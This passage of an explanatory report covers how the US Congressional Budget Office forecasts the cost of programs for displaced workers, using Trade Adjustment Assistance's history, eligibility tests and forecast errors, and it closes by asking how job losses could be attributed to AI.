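# Forecast and actual costs of programs for workers displaced by technology and trade

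## How governments forecast the cost of helping displaced workers

Displaced workers are people who lose a job because their employer closes, moves production or no longer needs the work, and who have little prospect of getting the job back. Many governments run programs for them on top of ordinary unemployment insurance. Some programs serve any displaced worker, and others serve only people who lost jobs for a particular reason, such as competition from imports. Legislators who want to create or extend a program need a forecast of its cost that accounts for layoffs that have not happened yet. Spending can change quickly. Income support under the main US program for workers hurt by trade rose from $257 million in fiscal 1978 to $1,622 million in fiscal 1980, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress.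 Any program for workers displaced by artificial intelligence would need the same kind of forecast.

### What the programs pay for

Those figures are for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 in the same law that gave the president wide authority to cut tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (2013), TAA's supporters argued that a government that opens the country to trade has an obligation to the people who are harmed by it. TAA stopped taking new workers when its authorization expired at the end of June 2022.

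Under the version of Trade Adjustment Assistance that Congress passed in 2015, a group of workers first petitioned the Department of Labor to certify that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Each worker in a certified group then applied for individual help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019), the program paid for training. Workers who had enrolled in training and used up their state unemployment benefits also received a weekly payment equal to their last unemployment check. For workers who finished training and left the program in fiscal 2015, the training lasted an average of 512 days and cost an average of $13,062.

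Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance instead of the weekly payment. It covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. People who looked for work or moved outside their home area received 90 percent of their expenses, up to $1,250 for the search and $1,250 for the move. In the European Union, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF) co-finances similar help after mass layoffs.

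### Scores and baselines

In the United States the forecast comes mainly from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people that Congress set up in 1974 as an alternative to the executive branch's numbers. By law CBO must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. This official estimate, usually called a score, shows how the bill would change government spending and revenue compared with current law. For changes to income and payroll taxes, CBO must use the figures of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a congressional committee with its own staff of estimators. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that CBO produces about a thousand estimates a year, each covering five or ten years. CBO aims for a figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

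Members of Congress use scores when they draft bills and decide how to vote. The House and Senate Budget Committees can also use them to enforce spending limits, though CBO describes its estimates as advisory. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws and attaches its own financial statement to proposals that affect the EU budget. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury and other departments cost new tax and welfare measures, and the independent Office for Budget Responsibility scrutinizes those costings before including them in its forecasts.

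A score measures a bill's cost against a baseline, which is the projection of spending and revenue under current law. CBO's baseline covers ten years and follows statutory rules about programs whose authorization has run out. Those rules can affect a score as much as any estimate of layoffs. CBO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) scored a bill to renew and enlarge TAA. The program's authorization had lapsed at the end of 2014, but Congress had funded it for another year, and the rules required CBO to assume that most of it would continue. The baseline therefore already included $8.9 billion for 2016 to 2025, and CBO scored the worker program at only the $2.7 billion that the bill would add, which left out most of the cost of running it. Wage insurance, by contrast, dropped out of the baseline after fiscal 2015, so its $0.4 billion counted as a new cost even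 though the benefit already existed.

The baseline in CBO's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) includes $5 million for TAA in 2026, $1 million in 2027 and nothing after that, so the score of a bill to reopen the program today would include nearly all of the program's cost.

The ten-year window also affects how a bill's cost appears to legislators. CBO and the Joint Committee estimated that the 2015 bill as a whole would reduce deficits by $88 million, because it paired the spending on workers with higher customs fees, Medicare savings and a narrower child tax credit. About $2.5 billion from these offsetting measures fell in 2025, the last year of the window, while almost all the spending on workers came before the end of 2022. The bill was subject to Congress's pay-as-you-go procedures, which track whether new laws add to the deficit, so its sponsors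 had to find offsets roughly equal to the forecast cost of the worker program.

Cost forecasts distinguish outlays, the money a program pays out in a year, from the money Congress authorizes or sets aside. For fiscal 2016, CBO expected the bill to add $478 million in authority to spend on the worker program but only $208 million in outlays. The two totals matched only over the full period.

The second distinction is between an entitlement and a capped program. An entitlement, which budget documents classify as direct or mandatory spending, pays everyone who qualifies and claims, so its cost rises and falls with the number of claimants. *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the president's fiscal 2027 budget, lists unemployment compensation as a major entitlement. A capped program can spend no more than a fixed sum, however many people qualify.

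Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) provided income support and wage insurance as entitlements with no spending limit, while a 2015 law capped its training and related services at $450 million a year. When an across-the-board budget cut took about $49 million from TAA in fiscal 2019, the Department of Labor took all of it from the capped training money and did not cut the entitlements. Ralph Smith of the Congressional Budget Office analyzed the proposed Reemployment Act of 1994, which would have created a "capped entitlement" to income support for some displaced workers in long-term training.

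### The cost equation

Most forecasts for an uncapped program come down to one multiplication, with a few terms added or subtracted at the end:

cost = (workers who lose jobs × share eligible × take-up × weekly benefit × weeks) + training and administration − savings elsewhere

Take-up is the share of eligible people who claim. Savings elsewhere are amounts that other programs no longer pay because the new one exists.

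The cost of Trade Adjustment Assistance is roughly the number of recipients times the average weekly payment times the average number of weeks paid. For fiscal 1978 (October 1977 to September 1978), *Staff Data and Materials Relating to the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (Senate Finance Committee, 1979) reported that about 157,000 people had received nearly $260 million, at about $68 a week for an average of 24 weeks. The rounded figures give an estimate of $256 million. The exact totals were 156,599 recipients, 3,820,407 weeks and $258,321,988.

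The $68 weekly benefit looks low because Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) only topped up unemployment compensation. The law set a worker's weekly support at 70 percent of the former wage, up to a limit, and then subtracted any unemployment compensation. The weekly benefit already accounts for the savings from this offset, so a state that raised its own unemployment benefits would have lowered TAA's cost.

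The 157,000 recipients are already the product of the first three factors. The committee's tables allow a rough reconstruction of that calculation for calendar years 1975 to 1978. The Department of Labor certified or denied petitions covering about 708,000 workers. It certified 62 percent of them, wholly or in part, and about 92 percent of the certified workers had received a first payment by the end of 1978, which gives roughly 403,000 recipients. These figures leave out workers whose groups never petitioned, so 62 percent overstates the eligible share of everyone who lost a job in those years. A forecaster working from total layoffs would need a much smaller percentage.

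Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. If a forecaster had projected the 1978 figures and each of the three factors had come in 20 percent higher, the cost would have been $443 million instead of $256 million, an overrun of 73 percent. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so 20 percent more recipients and 20 percent fewer weeks would leave the total 4 percent lower. Forecasters cannot count on this, because a recession tends to increase both the number of layoffs and the length of unemployment.

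The program's total cost has grown because both the number of recipients and the cost per recipient rose. Between fiscal 1977 and 1978, the number of recipients rose 41 percent and the average weekly payment 25 percent, while the average duration fell 3 percent, so the total rose 71 percent. The increase from 1978 to 1980 was much larger. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, which for 1978 is slightly lower than the committee staff's, the number of recipients grew from 155,005 to 531,895, or 3.4 times the 1978 level. Income support per recipient rose from about $1,660 to about $3,050, bringing the total to 6.3 times its 1978 level. A forecaster who had known the exact number of recipients in 1980 but assumed the 1978 cost per person would have projected about $880 million, little more than half of what the government paid.

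CBO's current baseline for regular unemployment benefits follows the same arithmetic. For 2026, CBO projects that 6.0 million people will start benefits and receive an average of $471 a week for 15.5 weeks. Multiplying these figures gives $43.8 billion, close to the $43.4 billion that CBO projects from unrounded numbers. By 2036, CBO projects that the number of people starting benefits will fall to 5.8 million but the cost will rise to $57.3 billion, because it expects the average weekly benefit to reach $634.

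The published score of a bill often does not show the separate assumptions behind its cost estimate. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that wider eligibility for Trade Adjustment Assistance would add 35,000 certified workers a year and $1.1 billion in extended unemployment benefits, or roughly $5,200 for each additional worker certified over the six years of wider coverage. That figure combines the share of certified workers who claim benefits, the weekly benefit and the number of weeks claimed, and the estimate does not separate them. If the cost forecast later proved wrong, readers could not tell from the score alone which of the three assumptions was off.

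The importance of the added terms depends on the program. From fiscal 1975 to 1981 the government spent $3.9 billion on TAA for workers, of which only $43 million went to training, relocation and job search. In fiscal 2019, training and related services accounted for $450 million of a $790 million appropriation. The multiplication therefore accounts for almost the whole cost of the 1970s program but less than half of the later one. Training costs can also be estimated by multiplying the number of trainees by the cost per trainee, but only up to the cap. In fiscal 1987, demand was so heavy that the year's $29.9 million for training was nearly gone after three months. When forecasters underestimate demand for a capped benefit, the program turns workers away, but the error doesn't appear in the budget total.

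### Six sources of uncertainty

In a primer for Congress, CBO (2025) lists six common sources of uncertainty in its cost estimates. The primer covers all kinds of legislation and does not link the sources to an equation, but each source affects some factors more than others.

| Source of uncertainty | CBO's example | Factors most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broad legislative language | A national study of school buildings, with the method left to the Department of Education | Share eligible; training and administration |
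| Insufficient data or research | Royalties on minerals from federal land, where the government has no full record of output | Any factor, especially in a new program |
| Behavioral responses | Service members given more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit | Take-up; weeks |
| Budget projections under current law | Food benefits that depend on future reviews of the cost of a healthy diet | Workers who lose jobs; weekly benefit; savings elsewhere |
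| Varied eligible population | Veterans who served in the seas near Vietnam | Share eligible |
| Dependence on a future event | Spills of hazardous materials from trains and trucks | Workers who lose jobs, and when |

Broadly worded eligibility rules let an agency change the share of workers who qualify without a new law. No petition under the 1962 rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) succeeded until 1969, when the US Tariff Commission, which then decided the cases, reinterpreted the statute and began to approve some.

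CBO lacked data for its forecasts as early as 1979, when a House bill proposed to extend TAA to workers at firms that supplied import-hit companies. In an estimate reprinted by the Senate Finance Committee staff, CBO wrote that the cost would depend on the number of supplying firms, the number of workers in them, the percentage certified and the cost per beneficiary. It had no ready data on which firms sold to trade-hit industries, so it adopted a Department of Labor figure of $100 million for 1980, which it called "very rough." That figure made up more than half of the $177.3 million that CBO projected for the bill's worker provisions that year. Before the bill reached a vote in the Senate, the department raised the total by 18 percent, to $208.5 million, after finding that the estimate had left out certain workers with jobs at more than one affected firm.

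To predict how people will respond to a program, estimators usually look for a similar choice that people have already made. Where that evidence is thin, CBO sometimes estimates the share of people in a few broad categories. In 2012, the Supreme Court in effect let states choose whether to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. CBO then estimated what share of the affected population lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, rather than guessing each state's decision. A forecaster could treat displaced workers the same way, estimating the shares who will train for a year or more, take the first job they find or never apply.

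Uncertainty in the baseline affects the score because a score is the difference between two projections, one with the bill and one without it, and both can be wrong. CBO's economic forecast includes the average probability of a recession over the period but does not predict when one will occur, so the error for a single year can be large even when the ten-year average is accurate. For a program that pays people who have lost jobs, the largest errors are likely to come in the years with the most claimants.

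A forecast of how many displaced workers will meet an eligibility test depends on a series of estimates, each with its own error. The Congressional Budget Office made a forecast with the same structure for a 2019 law on veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. It started from the number of veterans who had served in the area the law covered, then estimated how many were still alive, how many had a qualifying illness and how many already received compensation.

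CBO estimates the cost of possible future events from how often similar events have occurred. Its estimate for a 2023 railway bill assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or some $18 million a year, though it noted that the worst spills could cost several times the average. This method requires a record of similar events. In 1979 CBO warned that conditions in world markets, including a pending trade agreement and the unsettled oil market, "could dramatically increase" the cost of TAA, but it gave no figure. In fiscal 1980 the Department of Labor certified 684,766 workers, about four times as many as in 1978, after imports and layoffs hit the auto industry.

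## When a cost forecast counts as wrong

CBO measures the error in a projection by subtracting actual outlays from projected outlays and dividing by the actual amount. A positive result means the projection was too high. *An Evaluation of CBO's Projections of Outlays From 1984 to 2021* (2023) summarizes these errors in several ways, including the average error and the average absolute error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average error, so it measures whether projections tend to be too high or too low. The average absolute error ignores direction and measures the size of a typical miss. CBO groups unemployment compensation with all other mandatory spending except Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid. Its projections for this group five years ahead were 1.2 percent too low on average, but the average absolute error was 5.4 percent.

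When error is measured as a percentage of the actual amount, an underestimate cannot exceed 100 percent, but an overestimate has no limit. A forecaster who had expected income support under TAA to stay at its 1978 level would have been 84 percent too low in 1980, when spending was 6.3 times as high. A forecast of 6.3 times actual spending would be 530 percent too high. CBO describes a similar effect in 2020 and 2021, when emergency spending enlarged the denominator and so reduced the percentage errors.

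### Three reasons for a miss

Forecasters divide the gap between projection and outcome into three parts:

projected cost − actual cost = effect of later changes in law + effect of an economy that differed from the forecast + technical error

Technical error is whatever remains after the other two kinds of error. For example, workers may claim benefits less often than expected, training may take longer, or states may be slow to spend their grants.

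CBO removes the effect of new laws from its accuracy figures by adjusting the old projection with the estimate it made of each law when the law passed. If that estimate was wrong, the mistake is counted as technical error, mixed with errors from other sources.

CBO also counts most unexpected administrative decisions as error. *The Accuracy of CBO's Baseline Estimates for Fiscal Year 2019*, a 2019 Congressional Budget Office review, describes one such case. After CBO had finished its projections, the Department of Agriculture used its existing authority to offer $28 billion to farmers hurt by trade disputes. Floods also raised the cost of crop insurance. CBO had projected $14 billion for agriculture programs in fiscal 2019, and the government spent $32 billion. Because Congress had passed no new law to authorize the farm payments, CBO's method counted them as error.

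### Why a score is hard to check

Anyone can compare a baseline projection with the government's accounts once the year is over. A score is harder to check because it compares spending with and without the bill, and only one of them happens. In its 2019 review, CBO adjusted its projections with the original cost estimates of new laws because the actual amounts "cannot be identified in most cases."

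OpenTheBooks, a group that criticizes government spending, argues in *Scoring the Score Keepers* that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally reliable but its scores of major laws have been far off. It cites the Affordable Care Act, the 2009 stimulus and the Inflation Reduction Act. A forecaster can predict spending on existing programs well and on new ones poorly, so CBO's good baseline record doesn't rebut this criticism. But to call a score wrong, critics have to estimate what the government would have spent without the law, and that estimate can be wrong too.

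### CBO's record on total outlays

CBO's accuracy reviews focus on what it calls the budget year, which usually begins a few months after the spring baseline comes out. In its 2019 review, CBO reported that its outlay projections for the budget years 1993 to 2018 had an average absolute error of 2.3 percent.

The newest review, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), covers fiscal 2025, when the government spent $7.0 trillion. CBO's June 2024 projection, adjusted for later laws, was $121 billion, or 2 percent, too low. The average absolute error for 1983 to 2024 was about 3 percent. CBO (2025) found that it had underestimated outlays for fiscal 2024 by 6 percent.

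Projection errors are larger for years further ahead. For total mandatory spending, the average absolute error was about 3 percent for the budget year, 4 percent five years ahead and 6 percent ten years ahead. All 16 of CBO's ten-year-ahead projections of total outlays were too high, more than half of them by over 10 percent, largely because CBO expected higher interest rates. A score usually covers ten years, so the small budget-year errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of its later years.

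Errors in different parts of the budget can also cancel out in the total. In 2019 CBO underestimated mandatory spending by $34 billion but overestimated annually appropriated spending by $17 billion and interest by $14 billion, so its total was off by only $3 billion, or 0.1 percent. Actual spending on agriculture that year was more than double the projection.

A program the size of TAA barely affects total federal outlays. If CBO had projected $1 billion for TAA in 2019 and the program had spent nothing, the error in total outlays would have been about 0.02 percent. Spending on programs for people who lose jobs also varies more than most spending. CBO says it tends to underestimate this spending when a recession starts and overestimate it during the recovery. In the 2026 review, the average budget-year error was 9 percent for mandatory spending outside the three largest programs, but even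 that group is hundreds of times larger than TAA.

### Successive forecasts of TAA

CBO updated its projection of TAA with each new baseline and published it in a one-page table. The comparison below starts with the March 2012 edition of CBO's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* and continues with those of February 2013, May 2013, February 2014, March 2015, January 2016 and March 2016.

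Outlays in millions of dollars, by fiscal year:

| CBO baseline | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Error for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 1,099 | 980 | 964 | +136% |
| February 2013 | 1,006 | 968 | 961 | +133% |
| May 2013 | 898 | 947 | 961 | +128% |
| February 2014 | 734 | 823 | 867 | +98% |
| March 2015 | 594 | 656 | 775 | +58% |
| January 2016 | n.a. | 678 | 946 | +63% |
| March 2016 | n.a. | 542 | 725 | +31% |
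| Actual outlays | 482 | 415 | 502 | |

Every projection in the table was too high. The March 2016 projection was still 31 percent above actual spending, although the fiscal year was almost half over when CBO published it. The administration's forecast from early 2016, that TAA would spend $757 million that year, was even further off. For 2017, the administration forecast $728 million and CBO forecast $725 million, both about 45 percent too high.

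In most of the revisions, CBO lowered its projection for the current year and the next one or two but changed the later years much less. Between February and May 2013 it reduced the projection for fiscal 2013 from $772 million to $498 million and left the projection for 2017 at $961 million. In January 2012 it had projected $1,313 million for 2013, and by March 2012 it had reduced that to $1,051 million without changing any year after 2014. Each table therefore showed spending soon rising back towards $1 billion, which did not happen in any of the three years.

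CBO describes a similar delay in its Medicare forecasts. Growth in Medicare spending slowed between 1996 and 2002, and CBO took several years to recognize that the slowdown was more than a short-term departure from the trend. In both cases forecasters had to judge whether recent low spending was temporary. Based on the TAA tables, CBO seems to have repeatedly judged that low TAA spending was.

Outlays also depend on when states spend federal grants from earlier years. According to the Treasury Department's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*, TAA paid out $415.3 million in fiscal 2016. Of that, $191.5 million was provided that year, $148.1 million in fiscal 2014, and most of the rest in 2013 and 2015. A forecaster who knew exactly how many workers would enroll in 2016 could still have put their training costs in the wrong year.

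### Separating law, the economy and technical error

Changes in law do not explain why the 2012 projection was so high. TAA's rules narrowed in January 2014, when workers in service industries lost eligibility, and its authorization lapsed at the end of that year, but a 2011 law had already set both dates. Payments continued after the lapse because Congress funded fiscal 2015 at the narrower level. The important new law was the 2015 renewal, which CBO expected to add $208 million to outlays in fiscal 2016.

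The economy was one source of error. In March 2012 CBO expected unemployment to average 6.5 percent in fiscal 2016 and 9.7 million people to start regular unemployment benefits. By March 2016 it expected 4.8 percent and 6.2 million. Its forecast of the cost per claimant barely changed, from an average benefit of $322 a week for 15.0 weeks to $326 a week for 15.3 weeks. The forecast for regular unemployment benefits fell by a third, from $47.0 billion to $31.2 billion, almost entirely because CBO expected fewer claimants.

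These figures allow a rough division of the 2012 error. Suppose that TAA's cost would have fallen in proportion to the number of people starting unemployment benefits:

| Step | Fiscal 2016, $ millions |
|---|---|
| CBO's March 2012 projection | 980 |
| Change in law: CBO's estimate of the 2015 renewal | +208 |
| Economy: fewer people starting unemployment benefits | −354 |
| Technical error: everything left over | −419 |
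| Actual outlays | 415 |

Once the renewal is added, as CBO's method requires, the projection was $773 million too high instead of $565 million. The economy accounts for less than half of the $773 million, though this share is approximate. Training money has a cap and would not have fallen in step with layoffs, which makes the estimate of the economy's share too large. But layoffs caused by imports may have fallen faster than layoffs in general, which would make it too small.

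Two shorter comparisons isolate technical error better. In March 2015, when the law for that fiscal year was settled and the year was almost half over, CBO projected spending of $594 million, but the government spent $482 million. Between January and March 2016, CBO reduced its TAA projection by 20 percent for fiscal 2016 and 23 percent for 2017, although Congress passed no new renewal and CBO's unemployment rate forecast for the year did not change. CBO left its projections for 2019 and later years nearly unchanged, so it expected the renewed program to start more slowly but eventually cost about the same.

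### The 2015 score against the accounts

The cost estimate for the renewal bill includes extra outlays of $208 million in fiscal 2016, $420 million in 2017, and between $427 million and $444 million in each of the next four years. Adding the first two figures to the March 2015 baseline gives a forecast for the renewed program of $864 million in 2016 and $1,195 million in 2017. Actual outlays were less than half the forecast in both years.

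CBO's estimate of the renewal's effect could still have been right. If TAA would have spent $207 million in 2016 without the renewal, then the renewal added exactly the $208 million that CBO predicted, and the whole error was in the baseline. If TAA would have spent $415 million anyway, the renewal added nothing, and CBO's estimate of its effect was wrong by the full amount. The accounts are consistent with both cases. Comparing spending before and after the renewal doesn't settle the question either. Outlays fell from $482 million in 2015 to $415 million in 2016, the first full year of the renewed program, but that drop is not evidence that widening eligibility saved money.

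Wage insurance allows a better test because it had dropped out of the baseline, so the outcome without the law is close to known. Its score of about $0.4 billion was therefore an estimate of the benefit's entire cost until the middle of 2022, or a little under $60 million a year. The government committed $26 million to wage insurance in 2016 and $31 million in 2017, about half the average pace implied by the score. Two early years are too few to show whether the seven-year total was wrong.

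### The closure in 2022

The 2015 law let TAA's wider rules run until the end of June 2021 and kept a narrower version open for one more year. The program entered its final phase on July 1, 2022, when the Department of Labor stopped investigating petitions. From then on, it could serve only workers covered by earlier certifications who had lost work, or faced losing it, before that date. The department's Employment and Training Administration, which runs the program, reports in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* that the program's appropriation, after automatic budget cuts, fell from $466 million in fiscal 2023 to $29 million in fiscal 2024. The agency sent states only $14.4 million in fiscal 2025.

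Between the closure and April 21, 2025, states, unions and groups of workers filed 1,272 petitions covering an estimated 208,705 workers, according to the Employment and Training Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The department would have denied some of them, but there were too many for a fall in demand to be the main reason that spending collapsed.

In March 2016 CBO projected $862 million of TAA outlays for fiscal 2026. Its current baseline has $5 million. The closure probably explains only part of this gap, because TAA was already much smaller than CBO had forecast. In the March 2016 baseline, CBO projected $1,209 million for fiscal 2021, when the wider rules applied for nine months, but the appropriation was $597 million. If an open program had also cost half the forecast in 2026, it would have spent about $425 million. The closure would then explain roughly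 $420 million of the gap, and the earlier overestimate would explain the rest. The overestimate was probably larger, because TAA's outlays in 2016 and 2017 were about two thirds of its appropriations.

The closure of TAA is also hard to classify as a change in law, because the program closed on the date set in the 2015 law and Congress passed no later act to end it. CBO had projected spending beyond that date because its baseline rules required it to.

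### The dispute over baseline rules

CBO's baseline assumes that most expiring programs with projected outlays above $50 million in the current year will continue, a rule that kept most of TAA in the 2015 baseline. After a House Budget Committee hearing in November 2025, Representative Ben Cline asked CBO to list every way its baseline departs from current law and the dollar effect of each. CBO replied in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that the assumption that expiring programs continue added $1.8 trillion to projected outlays for 2026 to 2035 in its January 2025 baseline, including $1.1 trillion for food benefits. Together with rules about trust funds and expiring excise taxes, it accounted for $3.1 trillion of the projected deficit before interest.

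Critics object that such rules make renewals look cheap. The March 2015 baseline, for example, included $6.1 billion for TAA from 2016 to 2022, the years that the renewal covered. If CBO had measured the bill against a baseline in which TAA ended, it would have estimated the cost at about $8.8 billion instead of $2.7 billion.

The rules also treated spending and revenue differently within the same bill. Customs officials collect fees on vehicles, vessels and people entering the country, and spend some of the money on their own operations. Their authority to collect the fees was due to expire after September 2024. CBO's baseline assumed that the spending would continue past that date but the fees would not. CBO therefore counted a one-year extension of the fees as about $1 billion of savings. The bill's sponsors could use those savings to offset new spending on workers, although the extension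 only kept existing fees in place.

CBO answers that the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires these assumptions, and that its cost estimates typically also give the cost without them. In the 2015 score, CBO did state that the baseline included $8.9 billion of continuing TAA costs. CBO also defends projecting programs that Congress funds one year at a time, because leaving them out would make the projected ten-year deficit tens of trillions of dollars smaller and less useful for predicting government borrowing.

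Disclosure lets a careful reader recover the full cost, but it does not change the official figure that sponsors have to offset. The rule was still reasonable as a prediction. Congress had let TAA lapse and then revived it several times over five decades, so in 2015 it was more accurate to assume that the program would continue than that it would stop. That assumption failed in 2022. Because TAA is now far below the $50 million threshold, a bill to reopen it on the 2015 terms would receive a score roughly three times as large as the 2015 renewal did, even if CBO forecast the same spending.

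## Eligibility that depends on why a job was lost

If a displaced-worker program is open to everyone who loses a job, a forecaster can estimate the eligible share from ordinary labor statistics. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had a cause test, so workers qualified only if officials found that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Under such a test, the eligible share depends on a few words in the law and on how strictly an agency reads them, and both changed a great deal in TAA's first two decades.

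### The tests of 1962 and 1974

Under the 1962 law, three workers, their representative or their company could petition the Tariff Commission. The commission had to find that imports had increased "as a result in major part of concessions granted under trade agreements", and that the increase was causing or threatening unemployment at the firm. Workers who lost their jobs because a foreign product was simply better or cheaper, and not because of a tariff cut, therefore did not qualify.

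Officials certified 53,899 workers, or 44 percent of those who applied, from the first approvals in 1969 until March 1975, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Unions had supported the 1962 trade law partly because of Trade Adjustment Assistance, but by 1973 George Meany, president of the main US union federation, the AFL-CIO, was calling the program "burial insurance".

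The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff concessions. It required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to layoffs and to a fall in the firm's sales or production, and it gave eligibility decisions to the Department of Labor. The department certified about 462,000 workers from April 1975 to the end of fiscal 1978, and the government paid them roughly $555 million in income support. The number of workers certified rose from about 9,400 a year under the old test to about 132,000 a year under the new one.

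Most of that increase came from applications, which grew about tenfold, while the share approved rose from 44 to 63 percent. The new wording doesn't explain all of the increase, because the 1974 law also raised benefits and a recession had just ended when the new test took effect. But applications still covered about 215,000 workers in fiscal 1979, four years into the recovery, so the recession probably explains only a small part. The looser test seems to have led many people to apply who would have had no reason to under the old one.

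The sponsors of the 1962 law talked more about the kind of program they expected than about its cost. President Kennedy promised that it would not be "a subsidy program of government paternalism", and the bill's floor manager in the House said that most workers on income support would be in intensive training. Supporters expected the costs to last only for a period of adjustment, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Aho and Bayard (1984) doubted that the drafters of the 1974 law could have calculated its costs, because the earlier program had been so small and so little research existed.

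A 1974 forecast that assumed certifications would continue at their old pace would have been too low by a factor of 14. Aho and Bayard also found that the looser test was important in getting the 1974 act through Congress. The act gave the president authority to join a new round of trade negotiations, so legislators had a political reason to choose generous wording whatever it cost.

### The same words, read more strictly

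After 1980 the approval rate collapsed, although the legal criteria stayed the same.

| Fiscal year | Workers applying (thousands) | Workers certified (thousands) | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to March 1975 | 121 | 54 | 44% |
| 1978 | 255 | 166 | 65% |
| 1979 | 215 | 140 | 65% |
| 1981 | 355 | 51 | 14% |
| 1982 | 158 | 19 | 12% |
| 1983 | 267 | 56 | 21% |
| 1986 | 168 | 93 | 55% |

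Between 1979 and 1981 the number of applicants rose 65 percent and the number certified fell 64 percent. *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (Guth and Lee 2017) lists tighter eligibility among the changes of 1981. Congress voted that year to require that imports be a "substantial" cause of the losses instead of an "important" one, but rescinded the change before it took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment linked the fall in approvals to the new Reagan administration's efforts to cut spending. It cited a finding by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that the Department of Labor had begun to reject borderline petitions it would previously have approved. Petitions covering 50 or more workers got special scrutiny, and for a time an assistant secretary reviewed every one.

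A forecaster who knew exactly how many workers would apply in fiscal 1983, but assumed the 65 percent approval rate of the late 1970s, would have predicted about 173,500 certified workers, three times the actual number. From fiscal 1976 to 1983, the approval rate varied more than the number of applicants. The highest rate, 81 percent in 1980, was 6.6 times the lowest. The largest number of applicants, also in 1980, when the auto industry was laying off workers, was 5.3 times the smallest.

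The two factors are linked, since people are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal. The Office of Technology Assessment thought some workers stopped applying after 1980 because they wrongly believed Congress had abolished the program. Certifications are a better measure than spending for this purpose, because the 1981 law also cut benefits.

### Workers one step removed from the cause

The Department of Labor explained the refusals in the auto industry by saying that many of the 1981 petitions came from car dealers, which were service firms, and from parts makers whose parts were not being imported. A seat plant could lose orders because imported cars had displaced American ones, but its workers failed the test because nobody was importing the seats.

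The figures only partly support the department. Only about 700 workers at dealerships petitioned that year. The department rejected 41,563 parts workers and approved 11,929, a refusal rate of 78 percent, but it also refused 78 percent of workers at the assembly plants. In 1982 it certified 64 parts workers and only one worker from a plant making vehicles or car bodies, a result that the exclusion of suppliers can't explain.

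The 1979 House bill, for which CBO had only a very rough estimate, would have covered suppliers' workers, but Congress did not add them to TAA until 2002, along with workers at firms that finish or assemble the affected products. Guth and Lee describe several later changes to eligibility. Congress added service and public-sector workers in 2009, dropped public-sector workers in 2011, let service workers' eligibility lapse in 2014 and restored it in 2015. During the 2014 lapse, workers whose jobs had moved abroad could qualify on that ground only if the destination had a free trade agreement with the United States, as Mexico did and China did not. Each of these changes altered the share of laid-off workers who were eligible, with no change in the number of layoffs.

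### Who could show that AI took a job

An AI version of TAA would need someone to establish why jobs were lost, and the obvious candidate is the employer, who made the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives reasons why employers might overstate or understate AI's role. A company may blame AI for layoffs caused by slow sales or earlier over-hiring, because AI makes it look innovative. It may also play down AI to avoid trouble with its staff, or because it fears proposals to tax the technology.

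Even an honest employer may not know why a job was lost. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey on the reasons for mass layoffs, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year from 2004 to 2011 to work moving out of the country. Later research, which compared industries, associated rising imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since a factory can lose sales to Chinese imports without moving any work abroad, and the survey covered only layoffs that led to at least 50 unemployment claims. But employers see their own decisions, and much of the effect comes through the decisions of customers, suppliers and competitors, which is roughly the point the Congressional Research Service makes. A translation agency that loses its clients to AI may never have used AI itself, so its workers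 are in the same position as those who made car seats.

Workers know less than their employers about why a company cut jobs. A government agency could investigate, as the Department of Labor did for trade, but it would have less evidence to check claims against. Customs officials record imports by product, but there is no similar record of the work that AI does inside a company. More generally, according to testimony published by the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, federal data can't yet distinguish exposure to AI from its effect on the labor market. The 1974 criteria would also fit badly because they required a fall in sales or production, and a company that replaces staff with software may be selling more than before.

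Researchers may eventually be able to estimate how many jobs AI eliminates in a year, as they did for Chinese imports. That would help with a forecast, but an official still couldn't use the estimate to determine whether a particular person lost a job because of AI. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. It treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose jobs, though some of the bills depend on such measurements.

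### What layoff notices ask and what employers have answered

Most proposals so far would collect information but pay no benefits. Several build on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and its state versions, which require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. They differ on how much of a layoff must be due to AI.

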